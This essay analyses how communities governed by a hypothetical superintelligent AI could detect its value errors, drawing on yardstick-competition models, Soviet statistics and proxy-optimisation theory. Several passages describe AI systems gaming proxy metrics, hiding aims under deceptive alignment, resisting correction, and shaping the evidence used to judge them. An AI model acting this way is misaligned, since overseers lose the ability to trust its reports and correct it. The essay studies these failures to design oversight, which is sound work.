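# A Governing Superintelligence That Controls the Evidence Used to Evaluate It

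## A governing AI and the communities that might judge it

A governing AI is a superintelligent system that makes or carries out public decisions for many communities. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) uses "superintelligent" to mean general artificial intelligence that far exceeds human cognitive capacities and could transform technology and the economy much faster than people ever have. Such a system could still be wrong about what makes people's lives go well, and the people it governs would want a way to find out. One way is to let communities live differently and compare how they fare. But the same AI may compile the figures, carry news between communities and influence how residents think about their own lives.

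The arrangement is hypothetical because no superintelligent AI exists, and Bostrom and colleagues assume its arrival without offering proof. The relevant evidence comes from formal models, human governments that controlled their own figures, and current AI systems. Applying it to a superintelligence requires inference, which is sometimes loose. When officials in a finance ministry doctor its accounts, their critics are roughly as intelligent as they are. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed this rough parity.

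In this scenario, a single AI governs several communities, each with its own rules and way of life. One keeps a weekly day of rest, another allows no private cars, and another raises its children in common houses. People may move to any community that will accept them. The AI plans transport, allots medical appointments, assigns shifts and school places, and settles disputes between communities. It works within each community's rules, so its decisions produce different days in different places, but it applies the same idea of a good day to all of them. This arrangement doesn't require a tyrant, since the residents may have asked for it and may be better off under it on most counts.

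### Value error

A value error is a mistake in what the governing AI treats as good for people, rather than a mistake about facts. If the AI expects a new tram line to save commuters ten minutes and it saves them four, the AI has made a factual mistake, which anyone can detect by timing the trip. The AI makes a value error if it is right about the ten minutes but wrong about what people would willingly give up to save them, and timing the trip won't reveal that.

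A hypothetical AI governs twelve communities and undervalues unplanned time with friends and neighbours. It schedules work, clinics, classes, deliveries and childcare, giving sensible weight to income, health, skill and safety. It gives almost no weight to an hour when two neighbours happen to meet on a doorstep with nothing much to do, so it fills that hour. It staggers shifts to keep the trams uncrowded, and two friends who both used to finish work at five now finish at four and at half past six. It moves an exercise class into a slack evening. It has groceries delivered, which saves everyone a walk but empties the shop where people used to run into each other. Residents are still free to visit each other, and each change brings a benefit they would acknowledge if asked about it alone. Some of the communities accept the whole schedule, while others keep their evenings or one day a week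 out of it.

The AI in this example may predict the effects perfectly, so better forecasting would not help. It could know that chance meetings will fall by a third and still count the loss as close to zero.

The AI makes an error when it treats time spent talking on doorsteps as worthless to people who value it a good deal by their own standards. Calling this an error doesn't presuppose one right way to live. A silent religious order may have little use for such talk, and its members lose nothing they care about if their schedule leaves no time for it.

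Even a small loss of an hour a week per person would come to 600,000 hours a week across twelve communities of 50,000 members each, or about 31 million hours a year. Ordinary governments make mistakes of this size all the time, but the mistakes vary between officials and between towns, and officials eventually retire. A single system with a single set of values removes much of that variation. It applies the same low weight in every timetable and clinic rota, so errors that might otherwise have partly cancelled add up.

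*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) concludes that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) could feasibly hold to fixed values for millions of years, provided that most of the world's economic and military powers backed it and let it defend itself. Human institutions drift because people die, forget and want other things. An AI-run institution could store copies of its values in many places and use digital error correction to preserve them. In a hard case, it could consult a fresh copy of the original system, or ask many systems with slightly different histories and take the majority's answer.

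These devices guard against drift from the starting values, but they would also preserve any mistake in those values. If a system undervalues conversations on doorsteps, twelve fresh copies of it will all vote for the fuller schedule. *AGI and Lock-in* even considers an institution so cautious that it stops any reasoning that might change its values, including philosophy, and this would block the reasoning most likely to find the error.

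All this concerns what is feasible, and it assumes that somebody first works out how to give an AI the values they intend. *AGI and Lock-in* leaves open the possibility that almost nobody would build an institution whose goals they could not later change. Stability can also be desirable, since the same methods could protect liberal democracy. People who want their institutions to last therefore have, if anything, more reason to detect errors in those institutions' values than people who want a government whose values shift easily.

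### The hope placed in comparison

If residents who kept their evenings free are healthier or more content than the rest, the full schedule may be harming people more than the AI estimated. The hope that differences between communities will reveal such errors goes back to Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a work of political philosophy. Its last part describes utopia as a framework of many communities that people join, leave and reshape, with no single pattern imposed on everyone. Nozick distinguishes two ways of looking for a good society: a design device, which means working out one plan by thought and building to it, and a filter device, which means starting with many candidates and rejecting the failures. Filtering suits designers with limited knowledge, because rejecting what fails generally takes less knowledge than constructing the right answer. He also holds that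 people must try the candidates by living in them, not merely simulate them on a computer. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), turned a similar scheme into a story about islands where like-minded colonists live under written charters. A central authority, UniGov, keeps the peace between the islands, gives a free ticket out to anyone who wants to leave, and sends a teacher to tell every child what other communities exist.

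Neither writer had an AI government in mind, and the idea applies only imperfectly to one. In both schemes the central government does very little. Nozick wants a minimal state that protects people's rights, and UniGov exists mainly to stop communities from harming one another and to keep people free to leave. By joining and leaving, people therefore test each community's own way of life. A governing AI acts inside every community at once, so the communities share its errors, and someone who leaves over the schedule may find much the same schedule in the next community. How much people can still learn about those errors by comparing communities depends on how unevenly the communities apply the AI's policy. A simple formal model can make this relationship exact.

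One might also object that only the ignorant need filters, and a superintelligence is not ignorant. The objection has some force. Nozick doubted that any person or group he knew of could draw up an adequate plan for a society of beings as complex as themselves, and that doubt might not apply to a superintelligence. But he also asks who could have confidence in the plan, even if some great genius produced it. That question is about the people who have to live with the result. They may be unable to follow the reasoning behind the schedule, but they can, at least in principle, see how their neighbours are doing.

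*The framework for utopia*, Bader's critical study of this part of the book, works out what movement between communities would show. On his reconstruction, a community counts as utopian when none of its members would rather belong to any other community that they think could last. The members judge by their own standards, so nobody has to settle what the good life is. But staying shows approval only if nobody coerces the members and moving involves no hardship or loss. Otherwise they may know of a better place but stay because moving there isn't worth the burden. Their preferences must also stay the same during the comparison, because those preferences are the standard for judging the communities.

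Alexander's doubts are more practical. Americans can move freely among fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but very few do so for political reasons, because their property, friends, family and jobs are where they already live. For the same reason, a count of departures from the twelve communities would be hard to interpret. Friends and neighbours are a major reason people stay, so a schedule that left residents with fewer friendships would make leaving easier. Departures might then rise even where residents had no complaint they could name, or stay flat because all the alternatives were equally crowded. Anyone using the comparison to catch value errors has to look at how people actually live and hear from them, as well as track where they go.

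### Three governing AIs

The AI in the example has so far been honest but wrong. An AI with a different character could produce the same crowded evenings, and a check that works on an honest AI may fail badly on other kinds.

The honest but mistaken AI publishes accurate figures, answers questions and fills residents' evenings because it believes busy evenings are good for people. But nobody, including the AI, has thought to count doorstep conversations. People can ask wider questions by comparing communities on outcomes the AI did not choose and listening to residents. They can then show the results to the AI, which has no motive to bury them. It might still reply that residents misjudge what is good for them. The dispute is then no longer about evidence, and somebody must have the right to settle it.

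Now suppose the AI seeks good-looking results, and someone who notices the loneliness adds hours of social contact to the measures on which people judge it. The AI puts a twenty-minute neighbours' meeting into everyone's calendar on Tuesdays, and contact hours rise in all twelve communities. The count is correct, but contact hours are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure, and they no longer show how lonely people are. Rost cites formal work showing that a sufficiently capable optimiser can exploit rewards based on proxies. Telling such an AI about a gap in the measures may lead it to raise the numbers without fixing the problem. Checking it requires independent measurement, meaning measurement whose errors the governing AI neither causes nor can adjust, preferably of several things that nobody has asked it to raise.

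An AI that hides its aims may know exactly what an evening on the doorstep is worth to people and fill it anyway, perhaps because people who rarely talk among themselves rarely organise. It would present the schedule as a health measure, and the health figures might support that claim. Researchers call a related possibility deceptive alignment, which Rost describes as a model appearing aligned during evaluation while pursuing different goals in deployment. Inspectors then learn little from good results, because the AI may produce them to pass inspection. Even independent measurements of residents' lives could look good for years. Inspectors therefore have to examine the AI's records, its internal workings and its conduct when it has no sign that anyone is watching. They also need the power to stop the AI, since it has a reason to resist. Rost notes that whether a system capable of resisting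 correction can be made to accept it is an open research question.

An honest AI and one that hides its aims can look alike from outside. Both could govern communities with the same crowded evenings and rising health figures, and questioning them won't distinguish them, because the AI that hides its aims will give the honest AI's answer. People who assume honesty will choose simple checks that only an honest AI would respect. People who assume concealment will spend heavily on inspection and may shut down a system that they could have corrected by talking to it. Wrongly assuming concealment seems easier to undo than wrongly assuming honesty, which is a reason to set up the demanding checks early, before anyone has grounds for suspicion.

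### Control over the evidence

Nozick saw part of the difficulty. He notes that the actual world falls short of his model partly because finding out what other communities are like takes effort, and because some communities will probably keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Alexander's UniGov teacher addresses the second problem, and this works because the community has a motive to conceal the alternatives and the centre does not. But when the centre itself is being evaluated, the teacher works for the institution that the evidence might embarrass.

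A governing AI could control the evidence in three ways. It could control statistics by deciding what to count, how to define it and which figures to publish. It could control communication by running the channels through which communities hear about each other and editing what they carry. It could also control interpretation by shaping the ideas residents use to judge their own lives, so that someone who has not had a free evening in ten years might sincerely call their life full.

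## What comparing communities can reveal when the data are honest

Suppose for now that the governing AI uses none of this control. It counts what people ask it to count and publishes the figures unaltered. As with human governments, residents still see what the government delivers but not what it could have delivered. They can't tell from a high tax bill whether the roads are hard to maintain or officials are wasting the money.

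### Judging a government by its neighbours

People who can't observe their government's costs or effort judge it against neighbouring governments, and officials who know this try not to compare badly. Economists call this yardstick competition. Andrei Shleifer set out a theory of this kind for regulated firms in 1985. *How significant is yardstick competition among governments?* (Salmon, 2013) restates the version for governments that Salmon first put forward in 1987. He claims only that comparison reduces voters' lack of information. He also thinks the mechanism matters in regimes where elections don't count, because rulers need support other than votes too.

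Besley and Case (1992; final version 1995) turned the idea into a model in *Incumbent Behavior*. Each state provides one unit of a public service at a cost only the governor knows. A good governor charges taxpayers the cost, and a bad one adds a margin. Voters believe that any new governor has a probability p of being good. After seeing the tax, they revise their estimate of the chance that the incumbent is good, and replace him if it has fallen below p. A bad governor therefore survives when costs are low enough for his tax to look normal even with the margin. If F is the probability of such low costs, the probability that a governor is bad and voters keep him is (1 − p)F.

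Voters can compare their governor with the governor of a second state whose costs rise and fall exactly with their own. If one governor exceeds the usual cost by more than the other does, voters can be certain that he is padding the bill. A bad governor survives only if costs are low and the other governor is also bad, so the chance that a state has a bad governor and keeps him drops from (1 − p)F to (1 − p)²F. If seven governors in ten are good, that is a drop from 0.3F to 0.09F. Voters learn nothing from the comparison when both governors pad their bills by the same amount.

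Besley and Case tested the idea on governors' re-election bids in the 48 continental US states between 1960 and 1989. They had data on income tax liabilities for 85 elections and on income and sales taxes collected per head for 266. A tax rise made a governor more likely to lose office, and a matching rise in neighbouring states cancelled the effect. For the 266 elections, the two coefficients are 0.025 and −0.023, but each is only about one and a half times its standard error, so the direction is more trustworthy than the size. Besley and Case also credit Richard Zeckhauser with another explanation, that voters may have some idea of a reasonable tax rise and punish governors who exceed it, in which case neighbours' taxes matter only because they track what is reasonable.

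A laboratory experiment can avoid part of that problem because the experimenter decides what voters see. In *An experimental inquiry into the effect of yardstick competition on corruption*, Viceisza paired students as politicians and voters. Some voters saw only their own payoff, while others also saw a randomly drawn payoff from another group. These voters re-elected their politician less often when the gap between their own tax rate and the other group's was wider.

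*In Search for Yardstick Competition* (Bordignon, Cerniglia and Revelli, 2002) studied 143 adjacent municipalities in the Province of Milan, Italy. Neighbouring towns may set similar tax rates only because they face the same problems, so the study compared mayors who had to worry about voters with mayors who didn't. Among mayors who could stand again, the part of the tax rate that local conditions didn't explain moved with the neighbours' rates. This link disappeared among mayors who had reached their term limit and among those who had won more than half the vote in the first round. Shared problems are unlikely to explain the difference, since they would have affected those mayors' towns too.

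The Italian evidence that mayors act as though voters compare towns is stronger than the evidence that voters actually do. In the 97 towns with usable election results, neither a town's own tax rate nor its neighbours' had a significant effect on the incumbent's share of the vote. Bordignon and colleagues attribute this partly to the small sample and partly to having no measure of service quality.

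Better information does not necessarily improve conduct. *Yardstick Competition and Political Agency Problems* (Belleflamme and Hindriks, 2002) models politicians who may push through wasteful projects that look like useful ones. Comparing two places makes it less likely that bad politicians in both choose the wasteful projects, but it doesn't make it more likely that all politicians behave efficiently unless conditions in the two places match perfectly.

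Comparison can also reward the wrong people when places start from unequal conditions. Cortese, Di Liddo and Morone (2026), in *Yardstick competition under fiscal and administrative asymmetries*, model two towns whose voters see the quality and speed of a service, but not its cost or how much money politicians keep for themselves. If one of two otherwise identical towns can provide the service at half the other's cost, then by their formulas both incumbents keep the same amount in the first term, but the one in the cheaper town has a two-in-three chance of re-election and the other has a one-in-three chance. With slightly different administrative costs, the incumbent who takes more is also more likely to win. Cortese and colleagues sensibly recommend benchmarks that allow for local conditions, but someone then has to decide how much to allow.

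### One government behind every community

All this work compares separate governments. Bordignon and colleagues assume that whether one region's government is good or bad is independent of the others, as does the formula in Besley and Case. The second factor of (1 − p) in that formula is the chance that the neighbour's governor is also bad. If a single AI governs both places and is bad in one, it is bad in the other, so that chance becomes 1. The probability of keeping a bad government then returns to (1 − p)F, however many communities people compare. This is an inference from the formula, since Besley and Case don't consider a shared government.

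In a closer human case, towns sometimes provide a service jointly through a consortium, which leaves their voters with no separate performance to compare. Cortese and colleagues discuss earlier work in which self-serving politicians form consortia for this reason.

Residents under a governing AI can still compare communities that receive different amounts of its policy. This is like a drug trial in which every patient has the same doctor, but some take the full dose and others take little or none. A difference in their health may show what the drug does.

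### The gap between two communities

Let R be the published figure for a community, on some scale where higher is better. A simple model splits it into parts:

R = a − b·x + m

Here x is exposure, or how fully the community applies the mistaken policy, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The harm b is the number of points lost at full exposure. The term a covers everything else that affects life in the community, such as its wealth, the age of its members, and its weather. The reporting distortion m is the gap between a published figure and the actual condition, whether or not anyone intends it. In the model, harm grows in proportion to exposure and at the same rate in every community, which is seldom true of real harms.

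Take community 1, which accepts the AI's whole evening schedule, and community 2, which keeps its evenings free. Subtracting one figure from the other gives

R₂ − R₁ = b(x₁ − x₂) + (a₂ − a₁) + (m₂ − m₁)

Only the term with b in it measures the harm, so reading the gap as harm assumes that the other terms are small or average out. If both communities have the same exposure, the harm doesn't appear in the gap, however large it is. If the communities with full evenings are also richer, their wealth can mask the harm, and if they are poorer, people may blame the schedule for the effects of their poverty. A survey that adds ten points to every community's score doesn't affect the comparison, because equal distortions cancel, but a distortion that rises with exposure seriously biases it. If m = k·x, the gap between full and zero exposure measures b − k, and if k is as large as b, the harm doesn't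 show at all.

Where communities apply the policy to many different degrees, analysts would fit a line through the figures instead of subtracting pairs. The slope of that line gives an estimated harm of

b − cov(a, x)/var(x) − cov(m, x)/var(x)

in which var(x) measures how much exposure varies and the covariances measure how far a and m rise along with it. The same conditions apply. Exposure has to vary, and neither local conditions nor distortion may vary systematically with it.

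Suppose six of the twelve communities accept the full schedule, six refuse it, and the schedule lowers people's satisfaction with their friendships by 6 points on a 100-point scale. Communities would differ even without the schedule, so suppose also that the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 4. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error of 4 × √(1/6 + 1/6), or about 2.3 points, which makes the expected gap of 6 points equal to 2.6 standard errors. If people already know how much communities normally vary, chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about once in a hundred times. If they have to estimate the variation from the same twelve scores, it would do so about once in forty times.

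The expected gap is only an average over possible results. The last column of the table gives the chance that, when people know the normal variation beforehand, the measured gap would exceed two standard errors in the right direction. Two standard errors is a common but arbitrary threshold for taking a difference seriously.

| Situation | Expected gap in points | In standard errors | Chance of exceeding two standard errors |
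|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate figures, full exposure against none | 6 | 2.6 | 73% |
| Distortion of +4 in all twelve | 6 | 2.6 | 73% |
| Distortion of +4 in the exposed six only | 2 | 0.9 | 13% |
| Spillover halves the difference in exposure | 3 | 1.3 | 24% |
| Full exposure in all twelve, split into any two groups | 0 | 0 | 2% |

So even with accurate figures and a clean split, people would miss a real and fairly large harm about one time in four. Polling more residents wouldn't help much, because the standard deviation of 4 reflects differences between communities, and each community counts once whether it has five hundred members or fifty thousand. Adding communities would help, but restoring the spillover case to 2.6 standard errors would take 48 of them, four times as many. Even then, adding communities can't correct a distortion that varies with exposure. With 1,200 communities, a distortion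 of +4 in the exposed half would still leave an expected gap of 2 points, and people would be much more confident in the wrong answer.

### Errors that every community shares

When the policy reaches every community fully, each figure drops by 6 points and the differences between communities stay the same. Comparing the twelve communities therefore can't reveal this shared error, even when the figures are honest.

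Good statistical practice can even remove the traces of a shared error. Besley and Case include a separate term for each year to absorb whatever moves all the states' taxes together, so that they don't mistake the effects of a national recession for the influence of neighbouring states. In a study of communities under one AI, such a term would also absorb the shared error.

Partly shared errors may be more common than completely shared ones. A community that keeps its evenings free of the AI's schedule may still rely on the AI for grocery deliveries, school places and clinic times, so the low value the AI puts on chance meetings still affects it. If the community's exposure is 0.4 but observers assume it is 0, they will measure a harm of 3.6 points instead of the true 6. The measured gap also falls to about 1.6 standard errors, so they may well conclude that there is no harm.

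People could compare the present with the years before the AI governed. Exposure was certainly different then, but so was nearly everything else. If new treatments and higher incomes raise everyone's figure by 10 points while the schedule takes away 6, residents see a gain of 4 and have little reason to complain. Introducing each new policy first in a few communities chosen at random would separate its effects from the general improvement. This wouldn't work for policies already in force everywhere, so people would need a reference community kept largely outside the AI's government.

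### People who move and effects that spread

In Nozick's framework of many communities, people's freedom to leave tests each community. The same freedom can make comparisons of community averages misleading. Besley and Case consider a theory in which people respond to local taxes by moving. If everyone who disliked a tax rise left the state, only contented voters would remain and the governor would look more popular. They found the opposite, so moving had not removed the discontent in the American states. But they studied tax changes over two years, and people under a governing AI might have decades to sort themselves into communities.

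Suppose half the members of a scheduled community lose 12 points from the schedule and the other half lose nothing, for an average loss of 6. Half of those it hurts then move to communities with free evenings, where they recover. The remaining members lose 4 points on average, and the expected gap falls from 2.6 standard errors to 1.7. If everyone it hurts leaves, the gap disappears, even though the schedule is still as bad for anyone who dislikes it. Following the same people before and after they move would recover much of the lost information, because those who left gained 12 points. But moving changes many other things about a person's life, and those changes could also affect their scores.

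Sorting can also create a gap between communities even when the schedule does no harm. Sociable people may choose communities with free evenings, and they would be happy with their friendships under almost any schedule. Their figures would then be higher because of who they are, which the model includes in a. Readings from before the schedule began would reveal this, if they exist.

Spillovers can shrink the measured gap between communities even if nobody moves. A woman whose community keeps its evenings free may still suffer some of the harm if her sister and two old friends live in scheduled communities and can't see her when they are at an exercise class. People from scheduled communities may go to a neighbour's long suppers and suffer less than they would if they kept to their timetable. If exposure is really 0.75 in the scheduled communities and 0.25 in the others, the difference is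 half what the rules on paper imply, and the expected gap is 3 points. Observers who know this can double the gap to recover the true harm of 6, but that also doubles the standard error, so the result is still only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

Choosing communities further apart may reduce spillovers, but those communities are also likely to differ in more of the ways that the model includes in a. Besley and Case used geographic neighbours because they tend to suffer the same economic shocks and share news media. Bordignon and colleagues tried matching towns by income, population, unemployment and urbanisation instead, and none of these worked better than a shared border.

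### Slow harms and disputed outcomes

A government can change a tax rate in minutes, but Salmon notes that closing an income gap takes years. Friendships probably change slowly too. If the schedule does 0.6 points of damage a year, the total reaches 6 points after ten years, but after three years the expected gap is 1.8 points, or 0.8 standard errors. Waiting makes the harm easier to detect, but it also gives people time to move and communities time to copy each other's rules.

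Residents may not be comparing communities anyway. Salmon argues that voters normally have little reason to study their neighbours' affairs and would start comparing only if the differences became large. He thinks this still restrains officials, because they avoid decisions that would open a large gap. Extending his argument to a governing AI is an inference, but casual comparison would probably limit the size of its errors without removing the small and gradual ones.

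Whether a community is doing worse also depends on how much weight each outcome gets. Suppose the scheduled communities score 5 points higher on health and 6 points lower on friendship. An index that weights the two equally puts them half a point behind, but they come out ahead if health gets more than about 55 per cent of the weight. An AI that places almost no value on friendship would honestly build an index that favours its schedule, and the index would contain the error that people hoped to catch. Publishing each outcome separately avoids this, provided somebody measures friendship. Bordignon and colleagues observe a similar problem in the Italian model, where good and bad governments will set the same taxes if they can lower the quality of a service without citizens noticing. Citizens then cannot tell them apart by their tax rates.

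Communities also want different things. The silent religious order would score low on any count of conversations, but its members wouldn't mind. Each community can judge the effects on its own members by its own standards, but then an average across twelve communities may combine quantities that aren't comparable.

People can narrow the argument by asking the AI to forecast each outcome before the schedule starts. If an honest AI forecast no loss of friendship and the exposed communities lost 6 points, it was wrong about the facts and can correct its forecasts. If it forecast the full 6-point loss and thought the better health was worth it, more data on friendship won't change its mind, and the residents will have to say whether they would have made that trade.

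## When the governing AI produces the statistics

If the governing AI compiles the figures itself, nobody can assume that the reporting distortion is small or the same everywhere. A statistical office decides what to measure, how to define it, whom to ask, how to record their answers, how to adjust the results and what to publish. Any of these decisions could keep a harm out of the published figures, even if the AI never alters an answer.

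### One blind spot in policy and figures

The AI in the running example fills residents' evenings because it gives almost no weight to unplanned time with friends. This also affects what it measures. A ten-minute survey of all 600,000 residents takes 100,000 hours of their time, so a conscientious statistician would ask only about things that matter. The AI therefore asks about sleep, pain, income and safety, but not about who dropped by last week. It leaves that question out because it sees little value in the answer, not because it is hiding anything.

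Separate offices give some protection against this. If planners overlook something important one time in ten, and statisticians working independently do the same, both overlook it one time in a hundred. A single AI that does both jobs with the same values will overlook in the figures whatever it overlooks in the policy, so if it errs as often as the planners, the problem is missed in both one time in ten. Human planners and statisticians often share a background and its prejudices, so the advantage of separate offices is probably less than tenfold.

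An honest AI can still notice some harms that it doesn't measure directly. If lonely people sleep badly and see their doctors more often, an AI that tracks sleep and doctor visits will notice and look for a cause. It won't detect whatever part of the harm from loneliness doesn't affect anything it measures, and that part could be large, since people can miss their friends for years without falling ill.

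### From a question to a published figure

Suppose a resident asks the AI to measure friendship and it agrees. It must first define what it will count, and hours spent in company might seem reasonable. By that definition, the schedule has improved the social life of a woman who loses three fifteen-minute chats on her doorstep each week and gains an hour-long exercise class, because she spends fifteen more minutes in company.

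Residents might insist on a better question, such as how satisfied they are with their friendships on a 100-point scale. As before, suppose the schedule lowers the scores of half the members of a scheduled community by 12 points and doesn't affect the rest, for an average loss of 6. The people it hurts may have the least time for surveys. If 30 per cent of them reply and 60 per cent of the others do, they make up a third of the replies instead of half, and the measured average loss is 4 points.

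The AI then has to record the answers. If it interviews people aloud, it must decide whether "can't complain" means a score of 60 or 80, and an AI that considers friendship trivial may interpret the answer as contentment. It also has to interpret complaints. When a resident writes that she never sees her friends any more, the AI may record this as a request to move her class and close the case once it has moved the class.

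Statisticians also adjust figures to compare like with like. Adjusting for age makes sense, because the schedule doesn't change anyone's age. Adjusting for free time hides the schedule's main harm, which comes from reducing free time, even though the adjustment sounds just as sensible. If two thirds of the loss comes from having fewer free evenings, this adjustment shrinks a measured loss of 4 points to about 1.3. With the same twelve communities and the same variation between them, the expected gap falls from 2.6 standard errors to 0.6, and the chance of a gap larger than two standard errors falls from 73 per cent to about 8 per cent.

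These distortions don't cancel out when communities are compared, because the schedule causes them. People who are too busy to reply and people with few free evenings live mostly in the scheduled communities. The distortion therefore rises with exposure to the schedule, even though the AI doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

The AI can also use publication to hide any decline that still shows in the data. If it makes friendship one of twenty equally weighted items in an index, the full 6-point loss lowers the index by only 0.3 points. It could also publish the friendship series years late, or stop publishing it.

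### Soviet infant mortality

The Soviet Union published an infant mortality rate of 22.9 deaths per thousand births for 1971 and 27.9 for 1974, then stopped publishing the national series until 1986. In *Rising Infant Mortality in the USSR in the 1970s* (1980), the American researchers Christopher Davis and Murray Feshbach took the increase as a sign that health had worsened. In *Infant Mortality Trends in the Soviet Union* (1983), Ellen Jones and Fred Grupp argued instead that much of the rise came from better registration of deaths, especially in Central Asia, where officials had previously missed many of them.

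Barbara Anderson and Brian Silver showed in 1986 that Soviet statisticians left out some very premature or very small babies who died within a week of birth, though the international definition would have counted them. This lowered the reported Soviet infant mortality rate, but an unchanged definition can't explain a rise over three years.

Both sides may have been partly right. A rising rate can mean that more babies are dying or that officials are recording more of the deaths, and a government that punishes officials for bad figures discourages them from recording deaths. Continuing to publish the figures, with details of how registration was changing in each region, would have helped settle the question. The timing suggests that the figures embarrassed the government, but it doesn't prove that this is why officials withheld them.

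Readers abroad could at least see that a statistical series had stopped, and they drew conclusions from its absence. If a governing AI never starts collecting statistics on friendship, there is no such gap to notice. Outsiders have also checked human governments' figures against evidence those governments didn't produce, such as shop prices in Argentina and satellite images of lights at night. Whether anyone could do this under a governing AI depends on which sources of evidence it leaves under others' control.

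### Getting what is measured

So far the AI has had no incentive to favor particular figures, but it gains one if people judge it by them. For example, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay on how societies might gradually lose control to AI, contrasts improving people's reported life satisfaction with helping them live a good life, and reducing reported crimes with preventing crime. An AI can learn to improve a reported figure by trial and error. This works much less well for the goal behind the figure, because nobody gets a quick, reliable signal of success.

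Suppose the AI tries 1,000 small changes and keeps the one that raises reported satisfaction most. Some changes improve residents' lives, and others only affect their answers, perhaps by moving the survey to the morning after a holiday. Suppose also that the real effects and the reporting effects are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The best change will then raise the published score by about 4.6 points on average, of which about 2.3 will be real. If the reporting effects instead have a standard deviation of 3 points, the average published gain will more than double to just over 10 points, but the real gain will fall to about 1 point.

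Christiano expects people to notice such problems at first and repair the measures. But as the systems grow more complex, the repairs become too hard for people to reason out, and they use trial and error for those too. Police AIs might begin by reducing crime and end up suppressing complaints. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because looking prosperous is an easily measured goal. Christiano was describing an economy full of AI systems rather than a single government, so applying his argument to a governing AI is an inference.

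One objection came from Robin Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, which compared Christiano's fear with the economic literature on agents, meaning people hired to act for others. Hanson argued that economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, but that greater intelligence, all else equal, is not one of them. A twelve-year-old monarch, for example, isn't obviously worse off with cleverer ministers. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in those models are typically modest.

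Hanson's argument counts against the idea that a governing AI must serve people badly because it is clever. But he also lists hidden actions, noisy information about outcomes and a lack of close substitutes among the things that make agents troublesome, and a governing AI that compiles its own figures could have all three. A population with a single AI government can't ask one minister about another, as the monarch can. Many of these economic models also assume that somebody can enforce the contract, which may not be true of a governing AI.

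Tobias Baumann, commenting on Christiano's essay, doubted that the problem is new. He pointed out that human organisations already chase what is easy to measure, and that a general intelligence should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI need not have this weakness. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with machine learning, which works largely by trying things and doing more of what succeeds. Baumann's point seems stronger for a superintelligence than for current systems, because a superintelligence could probably work out how lonely people are without a survey. But it would act on that knowledge only if it cared about loneliness itself and not the score.

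*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* describes how the mathematician George Dantzig used a computer to plan his diet. He applied a method he had invented in the late 1940s for efficiently finding the best solution to a large class of problems. The computer recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list, it recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate sensibly. People often catch a bad proxy this way, but Dantzig could see that the recommendations were absurd. It is harder to notice that something is missing, such as conversations that people no longer have.

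Much of the disagreement is about whether people would notice in time. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, imagined an AI that reduces recorded crime by making the report forms longer. He argued that people would quickly see through this and would have to patch the AI many times before it found a method they couldn't see. Carl Shulman thought that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to undo the damage, and that people who had lost that ability would soon lose nearly everything. He also asked why an AI trained to produce good-looking video of the world wouldn't tamper with the camera. Christiano replied that most routes to tampering leave hints along the way that a weaker AI could recognise, though he expected this defence to fail eventually. This defence helps communities under a governing AI only if they have their own weaker AI and can give it access to the raw records.

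Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, examined why people might fail to reverse course even after some had noticed a problem. Politicians and companies benefit in the short term, society comes to depend on the systems, and people are better off for a while, so it is unclear whether anything is wrong. Clarke's human example of tampering is CompStat, the New York police's system for managing by crime figures. Officers who manipulated the figures were eventually caught, but Clarke thought machine learning systems might be harder to catch because people can't easily see how they work. Rohin Shah replied that researchers can inspect such a system more easily than a human brain, but conceded that one system replacing a whole institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution. A governing AI that produces the statistics would be such a replacement, and it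 would also remove the clerks who could notice a colleague's false entries and tell a journalist.

### When raising the figure does harm

In the example of the 1,000 changes, residents still gained something. They would lose only if the AI reduced something unmeasured to raise something measured. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models when this happens. In the model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources restrict how much of them people can have. An AI maximises a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. If it settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the AI could reduce a missing attribute further to increase one that the proxy includes.

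Their example is a system that recommends content online, whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The sum of the squares of the four can't exceed 100. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement, total value rises, levels off and then falls. The same thing eventually happens whichever two attributes they reward.

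Suppose a community's well-being is the sum of just two quantities, health and friendship, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The community starts with 6 units of health and 8 of friendship, and the AI raises health, the only figure it publishes.

| Health (published) | Friendship (not measured) | Well-being |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
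| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The published figure rises with each row, while well-being peaks when the two are equal and then falls to 10. Giving friendship a small weight barely helps. If the AI values it at 5 per cent of its true worth, friendship ends at about 0.5 and well-being at about 10.5.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also state a condition under which the damage can grow without limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or bad, and some attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall low enough. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of their model, Neth finds this condition, which he calls Compactness, both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because an attribute may be unable to fall far enough to do harm. In the health example, a community that started with 2 units of each would lose all its friendships, yet its well-being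 would rise from 4 units to 10. The condition is too strong because it excludes cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can do harm in those cases too.

Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance. It holds when something the proxy leaves out is currently above its minimum, and any possible world with that thing at its minimum would be worse than the present one. When it holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they started. The community that begins with 6 and 8 meets the condition, because without friendship it could have at most 10 units of well-being and it already has 14. The community that begins with 2 and 2 has only 4, so it doesn't. Residents can apply the condition by asking whether any improvement in their health could make up for losing all their friendships. Most people would probably say no, but people rescued from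 famine might reasonably say yes.

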